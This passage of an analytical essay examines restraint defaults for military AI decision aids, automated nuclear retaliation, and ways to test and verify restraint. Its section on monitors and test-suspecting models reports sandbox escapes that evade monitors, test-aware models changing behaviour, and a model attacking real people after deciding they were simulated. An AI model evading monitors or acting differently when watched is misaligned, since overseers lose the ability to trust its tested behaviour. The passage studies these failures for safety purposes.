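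A restraint default should exempt a ship's last-ditch defence. A small object a mile away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second, is very unlikely to be an airliner. The exemption has to stay narrow, though, because the Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado also believed a missile was coming straight at them.

Holding fire can also kill people far from the unit. If a drone spares a rocket launcher because its data are too old, the launcher may fire on a town that evening. Any policy of restraint carries this risk, but a commander can set the standard for firing by weighing these deaths against those from wrong strikes. Suppose a standard blocks 100 strikes in a month, of which 90 would have hit the right target and 10 the wrong one. If each correct strike would have saved one life and each wrong one would have killed five people, the standard allows 90 deaths and prevents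 50, so it is too strict. If jamming raises the number of wrong strikes to 30 of the 100, the same standard allows 70 deaths and prevents 150.

The legal duty to verify a target applies even when such totals favour firing, and a commander would not know the numbers this precisely. But a force that records how often its aid abstains, and later finds out what the targets were, could at least tell whether its standard was badly wrong.

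### Automated retaliation

The objection to restraint in nuclear forces is that it could invite the attack it is meant to prevent. If an enemy believes that cutting communications will stop retaliation, it has a reason to strike first. Some writers conclude that retaliation should be automatic. According to War on the Rocks, the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond without a human decision. Making the response more automatic would reduce what an enemy could gain by testing its opponent's willingness to retaliate.

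The best-known recent version is Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They argue that faster or harder-to-detect missiles may leave a president too little time to decide, perhaps six minutes. In their system, the president would choose responses in advance, and AI would detect an attack, select the approved response that fitted it and direct the launch. They present this as one of four options. The others are forces that can better survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on warning of an attack, and weapons that put the enemy under the same time pressure. They write that the choice between the options is not their main concern, so they are less committed to automation than the title suggests.

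Unlike the Soviet Perimeter, their system would choose the response itself. They concede that AI often fails and that a program cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way it can learn the board game Go.

O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet* that the threat is mostly old. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, which gives leaders more time. For decades, submarines off the coast have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. The argument is convincing for glide vehicles but only partly for cruise missiles, because an old danger can still leave a president very few minutes to respond.

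O'Brien's argument about lost data is stronger. Both players in Go can see the whole board, but in a war the enemy would feed the system false data and attack its sensors and communications. A system that reacted to every lost feed might start a nuclear war because of a broken cable, while one designed to tolerate such losses would have little advantage over the people it replaced. O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft and letters of last resort on submarines.

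These measures best answer the deterrence objection because, like Britain's submarines, they assure retaliation without making it fast. Lowther and McGiffin object that a country relying on such forces must accept many deaths in the first strike. But an automatic launch would not stop the missiles already in the air either, though it might destroy some that the enemy had kept back. The deterrence objection is stronger for a country whose few weapons might not survive a first strike. Its leaders might think automation is their only way to make retaliation certain, but they also have the least margin for a false alarm.

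Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automated threats are more convincing. In September 2023 they asked 800 British adults to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other a computer would. People who read the automated version thought nuclear use about 12 percentage points more likely. Of those readers, 20% strongly opposed NATO using missiles or strike aircraft, compared with 11% of those who read the other version.

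A second survey of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, again found that automation made the threat more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant. In the third experiment, 117 members of the UK Parliament considered both versions. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat, yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was in charge, the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate or found it easier to justify backing down.

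These results modestly support Schelling's idea. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on, which a real government might find hard to prove to an enemy. The scenario also involved a threat made to protect an invasion, so the results are indirect evidence about deterring a nuclear first strike. In the first survey, people thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely under automation, though the answers from members of Parliament showed no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems and warn that other states may want them for blackmail.

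Schneider suggests that an authoritarian ruler might instead build an automated system because he does not trust his officers to obey a launch order. The system's purpose would then be to remove the restraint those officers might show.

### Human control is not the same as restraint

Most governments that have spoken on the subject reject automated launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, and cites the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi. In September 2026, two Democratic members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, urged President Trump to seek a commitment from Xi on the same point, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026).

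Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers more than nuclear weapons, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points out that governments have not yet formally committed to renouncing automated launch.

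Even a binding promise of human control would not make restraint the default, because a president who approves a launch within six minutes, on the advice of an aid that has lost half its sensors, is still in control. Kimball therefore calls human control necessary but insufficient. He also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove much of the time pressure.

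A military can make AI restrained in recommending a launch and still use it elsewhere in its nuclear forces. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI, if used properly, could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces more resilient. The use of AI in nuclear forces is a less urgent question in Washington for now than the debate suggests. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence and office work.

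### An aid that crews switch off

Crews may stop using an aid that abstains too often. If jamming keeps the data below the standard the aid requires for nine hours out of ten, the crew will get no recommendation for most of their watch. They may stop reading the aid's messages, lower the standard or turn the aid off. Schneider warns that users who have not learned to question AI may trust everything it tells them or nothing, and that a force that trusts nothing will be unable to respond.

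Whether restraint should be the default depends on what the crew get when the aid abstains. A blank screen is useless, but a message that a camera could identify the ship in 90 seconds gives them something to do. The aid could also abstain on one target at a time, so that a single bad track doesn't stop it from advising on the others. Commanders should set a different standard of evidence for a trench near a jammer than for a headquarters with buried cables, since a standard that the available data almost never meet would effectively ban the aid's advice.

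Crews will still sometimes need to override the aid. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That person could also record why the crew fired after the aid abstained. This would discourage careless overrides, but the record would have to be short during an attack. Nobody seems to have tested how often a military aid can abstain before its users stop relying on it, so this objection remains open.

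### Four rules compared

When the data fall below the standard, a force's rule could be to always hold, continue the last approved task, act only in self-defence, or set the default based on how reversible the action is and how much time is available.

Under the fourth rule, the aid may recommend an action on thin evidence if the crew could undo it. If they could not undo it but have time to check, the aid recommends the check. If there is no time either, the aid may recommend force only against objects that meet narrow criteria for speed, distance and heading, which the commander set before the mission. A nuclear launch never qualifies. The table shows how each rule would work if it governed the whole system and not just the aid's advice:

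| System | Always hold | Continue the last approved task | Act only in self-defence | Reversibility and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance drone | No effect, because it is unarmed | Finishes its route and stores the images | No effect, because it is unarmed | Keeps filming, but turns back near a border |
| Strike drone | Breaks off even an approved attack | Attacks the approved target, however old the approval | Returns without attacking | Finishes an attack that is seconds from impact, but otherwise waits or returns |
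| Ship defence | Does not fire, even at a real missile | Follows the last order, even if friendly jets are now returning | Fires at anything that seems to be attacking | Uses decoys first, and fires at close, fast, incoming objects |
| Nuclear warning | Recommends no launch | Follows the alert plan, which may end in a launch | May treat a launch on warning as self-defence | Recommends more checks and moving bombers to safety, but no launch |

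Always holding fire is the easiest rule to write and test. It suits nuclear warning, where Lieu and Markey take a similar view, but it would leave a ship defenceless. For conventional forces, campaigners against autonomous weapons come closest to supporting this rule. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. Read strictly, that would stop any weapon that has lost its communications link. UN talks in November 2026 produced no such law. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers watered down the outcome.

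Continuing the last task respects the decision a person made, and is roughly what Horowitz defends for missiles that nobody can recall. This rule works well for seconds but poorly over hours, because approvals go out of date.

Limiting force to self-defence matches the authority US commanders already have when out of contact. This limit gives less protection than it seems to, because it depends on the crew correctly recognising an attack. For example, the captain of the USS Vincennes believed he was defending his ship when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

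The fourth rule handles all four systems best. People who disagree about speed have proposed parts of it. Phua wants leaders to ask whether others can see a response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows their later options. He accepts that delay is sometimes too dangerous. Annett's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (2026) argues that commanders should exercise authority at machine speed, but also that the human role should change with tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation. In her scheme, a person may approve each decision, supervise the machine and intervene, or shape its aims and thresholds. A distant commander who loses the link can no longer do the first two, so the thresholds have to be right before the mission starts.

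The rule has weaknesses. A step that one state can reverse may look to another like preparation for war, which is why Phua's question about visibility matters. The rule also depends on an estimate of the time left, and an enemy can make a harmless situation look urgent, so urgency alone must never count as evidence that a contact is hostile.

Much would depend on the criteria for the last few seconds. The Iranian crew who shot down Flight PS752 thought they had very little time, and a test of heading would have failed because their radar was misaligned with north and gave the wrong direction. The misalignment did not change the height the radar measured, and the airliner was climbing steadily after take-off. The Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down was also climbing steadily. A rule against firing without approval at anything in a steady climb could have protected both. Some missiles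 climb shortly before they hit, so the commander would have to limit the rule to long climbs and accept that it might occasionally let a real attacker through.

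## How could restraint be verified?

If a commander orders an aid to "hold back" when its data are poor, the order is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies a condition, an output and a rate. For the coastal battery, the claim might be that when nobody has identified a ship, the aid recommends force in at most 1 case in 1,000. The testers must also define "identified", perhaps as a transponder signal and a camera image that agree.

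An aid that never recommends force passes this test, even if it detects nothing. The claim therefore needs a second limit, for example that the aid must warn the crew of at least 99 in 100 real attacks in time to act. The two limits are compatible because a restraint default allows warnings. But an aid could meet both by warning about every fishing boat, so testers should also cap false warnings, perhaps at one per watch.

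The limits should apply to the aid and crew together. CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures of a system or its parts may not match its performance in operations. A classifier could label 99% of stored images correctly and still mislead a crew if the display leaves out the word "unidentified".

### Removing, delaying and contradicting inputs

Laboratory testers start with a scenario whose correct answer they know. They run it with complete data, repeat it with one input missing, late or false, and compare the two outputs. Suppose a ship is approaching the battery. Its transponder identifies it as a ferry, the radar shows it heading for the harbour at 25 knots, and the aid recommends no action. The testers then delete the transponder signal and run the scenario again.

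The deleted transponder signal was evidence that the ship was harmless. Without it, a good aid would report that transponder data are missing and suggest a look with the camera. An aid should fail if it calls the ship a probable attacker because the only evidence left is that the ship is moving fast towards the harbour. It should also fail if it recommends no force but doesn't mention the missing data, since the crew would not know how little evidence they have.

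An aid can detect that a message is missing only if the message was due, such as a receiver's regular signal that it is working. Software cannot detect the loss of an unscheduled message, such as a villager's report that families have moved into a house. A fair test in such cases is whether the aid avoids reporting that the house is empty.

Testers need to test delays separately because old data can look fresh. They can hold back a position report for ten minutes and check whether the aid dates it from when it was measured or when it arrived. To test contradictions, they can change one report and check that the crew see both versions. The scoring must also give credit for abstaining, which WARBENCH's scoring did not do.

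An aid with 12 inputs, each of which can be present, missing, late or false, has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible combinations of input conditions. Combinatorial testing can cover every pair of conditions for any two inputs in a few dozen runs. It would catch a fault that appears whenever the transponder is missing and the radar is late, but might miss one that appears only when the camera image is also false.

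These tests need few enough resources that evaluators can run thousands of them. Because only one thing changes at a time, the tests show what caused the change in advice. Their main weakness is that they cover only the failures somebody thought of.

### Jamming real equipment

Deleting a file removes information much more cleanly than jamming a radio does. Real links fade, lose half a message or come back at a bad moment, as the Reaper's did at Kanoya. Trials with real hardware can find faults in cables, clocks and switches that a simulation leaves out. If real crews take part, the trials also show whether people read the aid's messages and what they do when it abstains. One useful trial would cut the network without notice, let a weaker local model take over, and measure whether the crew trusted the advice as much as before.

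Even then, crews on a test range know that no missile is coming. Testers can imitate only the enemy jammers they know about, and they have to limit any jamming that could affect civil aircraft. Each trial also takes people, fuel and range time, so a force may run only a few dozen. Jamming trials are therefore a good way to find faults, but they provide little evidence that faults are rare.

### Proving the fallback logic

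A formal proof covers every case that a mathematical model of a program allows, whereas a test covers only the cases somebody ran. Proof works best on small programs, such as the logic that decides whether an aid may recommend force at all. A commander's standard could take this form:

**The aid may recommend new force only if (two independent sensors agree on the target) and (its position is less than two minutes old).**

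A ship's last-ditch defence would need a separate exception to the rule. A program called a model checker then works through every state the logic can reach, including awkward cases such as a link returning just as a timer runs out. If it finds a sequence of events that breaks the rule, it lists those events so that engineers can fix the fault. If it finds none, the rule holds for every sequence of events in the model.

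The proof does not cover whether the inputs are true. Two sensors may agree because they share a faulty feed, and a proved rule about heading would fail if the radar were misaligned. Many systems also take their time from navigation satellites, so a spoofer could shift the clock and make an old position look new. A local clock that no radio signal can reset would remove most of this risk.

Engineers can also prove simple properties of small neural networks. For a large language model, the harder problem is writing down what to prove, because no formula defines a civilian or a hospital. Proof is therefore more useful for checking the limits placed around a learned model than for checking the model itself.

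### A monitor that can overrule the model

A runtime monitor enforces such limits while the aid is working. It is a simple, separately verified program that sits between the learned model and the crew's screen. Each time the model makes a recommendation, the monitor independently checks how old the data are and whether the sensors are working. If the data do not meet the standard, it blocks the recommendation and displays the reason. American F-16 fighters carry a comparable system, which takes over when it calculates that the jet is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the jet is safe.

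The monitor stops any recommendation that breaks the limits from reaching the crew, so nobody needs to understand the model's reasoning. But if the monitor and the model receive the same false track, the monitor will let the bad advice through.

A monitor that checks only formal recommendations could also miss advice that a language model implies. The model might put a contact at the top of a list and describe it as "almost certainly a missile", which a frightened crew could easily read as advice to fire. Designers can prevent this by restricting the model's output to a few fixed fields, but the crew would then lose the written explanations, which are one of the main reasons to use a language model.

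Some developers use a second language model as the monitor, which gives much weaker assurance. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes this as common practice and finds that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. The report is from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models before their release.

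In one experiment, researchers had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do. The monitor could see the models' actions but not their written reasoning. According to a news report in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

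The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the model's usual safeguards were off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A language model can still be a useful extra check because it may detect problems that no fixed rule describes, but it should not replace the simple program.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

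Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials with identification missing, and the aid never recommends force. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit on p is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

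| Independent trials | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% |

If an aid fails even once in 3,000 trials, the test therefore does not show with the required confidence that it meets the target of 1 in 1,000. A test that allowed one failure would need about 4,750 trials. Testers must fix the number of trials in advance, because if they keep adding trials until the result looks good, they will pass too many bad aids. Testing the limit on missed attacks takes far fewer trials. If an aid warns of all 299 simulated attacks, testers can conclude with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of attacks like them.

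Even a 0.1% failure rate can be too high for a large force. If 200 aids each assess 50 unidentified contacts a day, they make 10,000 daily assessments, and ten of those would result in improper recommendations.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often build a large set of trials by changing details in a few scenarios. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 variations each, such as a different hour or a slightly different speed. If the aid always responds the same way to all 30 variations of a scenario, the testers have only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 3%.

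Most cases are less extreme. If the correlation between results within a scenario is 0.1, a standard correction gives:

effective trials = 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 770

The upper limit is then about 0.4%, four times the target. Adding new scenarios therefore helps much more than adding variations of old ones.

An adapting enemy weakens the result further, because the limit applies only to situations like those tested and an enemy will look for different ones. Suppose the aid's true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted rate. An enemy who captures a copy and tries 3,000 random variations has a 78% chance of finding at least one that makes the aid recommend force. The enemy can then recreate that situation when useful, perhaps to make a battery fire on a neutral ship.

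If an enemy may capture a decision aid, a force can prepare by paying a separate team to attack it. The team can report how many hours of work it took to find the first failure, though it cannot produce a reliable failure rate. For such an aid, the number of hours is at least as important as the number of trials without a failure.

### Models that suspect a test

All these figures apply in the field only if an aid behaves there as it does in the laboratory. That is a reasonable assumption for a program that calculates an aircraft's range, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently.

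AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) presents findings from the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. The figure does not show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether that belief changed what it did.

Other experiments suggest that a model's behaviour can change a great deal when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple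 of days and the comparison covers a single task, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, a fivefold drop from one sentence would be larger than most of the differences a military tester wants to measure.

A model can look less safe in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

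A laboratory figure for restraint could therefore be too high or too low, depending on what the model predicts the testers want. Developers have published little that would let anyone correct for this. Anthropic's auditors linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts they examined. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

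Tests of how an aid handles missing data are probably among the easiest for it to identify as tests, because a scenario with half its reports blank and two sensors contradicting each other looks artificial. A real battle under jamming also looks artificial, so the aid might misclassify it as a test.

During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Military testers should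 likewise count a reckless recommendation as a failure, even if the model wrote that it was in an exercise.

The best check is to run the aid on live data during ordinary patrols, hide its output from the crew, and compare the results with the laboratory's. Suppose it recommends force against unidentified contacts in none of 3,000 laboratory trials but in 6 of 3,000 comparable patrol cases. If the true rates were equal, all six would occur on patrol only 1.6% of the time, so the testers should suspect that the laboratory result is misleading. Peacetime patrols rarely involve jamming or real attacks, however, so this method cannot replace the other tests. Formal proofs and simple monitors avoid the problem of misleading laboratory results, because they work the same way whether or not the model distinguishes tests from real use.

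### What US rules require

DoD Manual 5000.101 partly fills the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves for separate decision aids. The manual, which took effect on December 9, 2024, sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions (DoD, 2024). It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI, which is broad enough to include an aid that ranks targets at a headquarters.

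The manual includes several of the methods described above. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. The data must represent real operations, allow for false inputs and include situations unlike those in the training data. The manual lists combinatorial testing as one suitable technique and requires testers to use simulation to explore how a system performs in degraded states. Testers must also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

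The manual also covers some changes that could invalidate earlier tests. Testers must consider the effects of compressing a model to fit different hardware, a sensible precaution given how badly small models did after compression. Once a system is in service, they must support monitoring that can detect changes in the data and return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual does not set a maximum rate of wrong recommendations. Each programme chooses its own measures, so one aid could pass with a failure rate that another programme would reject. More importantly, the manual as issued expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It is due to be updated when test methods for them mature. Language models are generative AI, so the main testing rules do not cover the aids whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

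The Pentagon has also published advice on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025. A guidebook on autonomous systems (DoD, 2025) followed that September and includes a section on Directive 3000.09.

The office that oversees operational testing shrank while the advice grew. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed, and the director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), it went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of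 Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) puts the starting number at 94 employees instead, and adds that 15 service members would work alongside the 30 civilians.

Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions on weapons but would not necessarily affect safety. A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

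Members of the armed services committees reported more of the auditors' findings in a letter to Hegseth dated August 12, 2026, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The letter strongly opposes the cuts, but it cites the GAO report page by page. The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. Staff had no access to a central collection of test data for about two months because the order had also ended the contract with the institute that managed it. By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster purchasing route, and the auditors were concerned that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing.

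The letter also objects that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31. These reports were already public, and without them outsiders are much less likely to learn whether an aid failed its tests.

Congress has partly pushed back. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a set of subcommittee proposals from May 2026, would go further by making the Pentagon set testing requirements for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. It also calls for rapid revalidation (quick rechecking after a system changes) and a programme to report and track AI incidents.

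These proposals address the right gap because they cover advice as well as weapons, but people are needed to apply new rules. In December 2025, before its review of the cuts, GAO made 13 recommendations on test policy, such as involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, according to the lawmakers' letter, it had not acted on any of them.

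### What another state could check

A foreign government has a harder task, because it cannot run these tests itself. Even if it were allowed to inspect the software, the owner could load a different version an hour after the inspectors left. Disclosure is also risky for the owner, because an enemy who learns that an aid abstains when its data are two minutes old knows how long to jam it.

Cryptography can help a little. A state could publish a hash of a weapon's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The state would not have to reveal the software then, and inspectors could later confirm that a copy matches the hash. But they could not tell whether the weapon was running that copy or whether a hidden second computer was making the decisions.

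Declarations are the easiest measure to agree on and the weakest. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not define "human control" or provide for any inspection or exchange of data. Either country could let software do everything except give the final launch order and still claim to have kept its word.

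The United States and China had made an unverifiable nuclear promise before. In June 1998, Presidents Clinton and Jiang announced that their countries would not target strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Neither side could check the other's targeting computers, and crews could have restored the targets quickly.

The wider agreement between Trump and Xi in November 2026 has the same weakness. Such statements still have some value. After Lima, either government would find it harder to justify an automated launch system to allies or its own officials, and each side's diplomats can press the other to explain what it means by control. As a next step, each country could usefully describe what its forces do when communications fail, without giving exact thresholds.

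Observed exercises would provide more evidence. Foreign officers could watch a unit lose its communications links and see whether it held fire. European states already invite observers to large exercises under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building rules. But the host chooses the unit and can prepare both the crew and the software. Letting the visitors choose when the jamming starts would make each exercise more informative, but there would still be few exercises. Five without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 45%, with 95% confidence. Observers would learn more about the procedures than about how reliably units follow them.

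Incident hotlines can limit the damage when restraint fails, although they do not verify it in advance. A state whose armed drone has lost its link and is approaching a border could give its neighbour the drone's route and explain that nobody ordered an attack. The neighbour would have to decide whether to believe this, since an attacker could tell the same story. Hotlines also depend on someone answering, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The message must then reach the crews concerned, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch never did. A hotline for AI incidents would therefore work best with fixed message formats and regular practice, including drills in which the main line is down.

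Shared test standards would let states compare their claims. Without them, two governments could both promise that an aid "rarely" recommends force without identification, when one means 1 case in 100 and the other means 1 in 100,000. A common standard could define missing identification, set a matching limit on missed attacks, and specify how to count similar scenarios. Each state could then test its own systems on secret data. Other states would have to trust the results, but even rivals have a selfish reason to test properly, because an aid that recommends firing on a neutral ship may start a war its owner doesn't want.

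Inspecting hardware interlocks offers the firmest evidence, but only for the narrow claim that a computer cannot activate a launcher without a person. An interlock is a physical barrier, such as a key switch that breaks the circuit between the computer and the launcher. If the switch only turns by hand, no software update can close it. Inspectors could trace the wires and test the switch while the computer stayed covered. New START, the US-Russian arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, set a precedent by letting inspectors count the warheads on missiles while covers hid the warheads' design.

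An interlock cannot show whether the person with the key will exercise restraint, and the owner could add a bypass later. Tamper-evident seals and repeat inspections at short notice would make a bypass riskier to install. A separate launch path, such as the Soviet Perimeter rockets, would be harder to find. Inspection is therefore most practical for a small number of large, fixed launchers, where a hidden change would take time and leave traces. It would be much less useful for drones that an army builds by the thousand and updates from a laptop.
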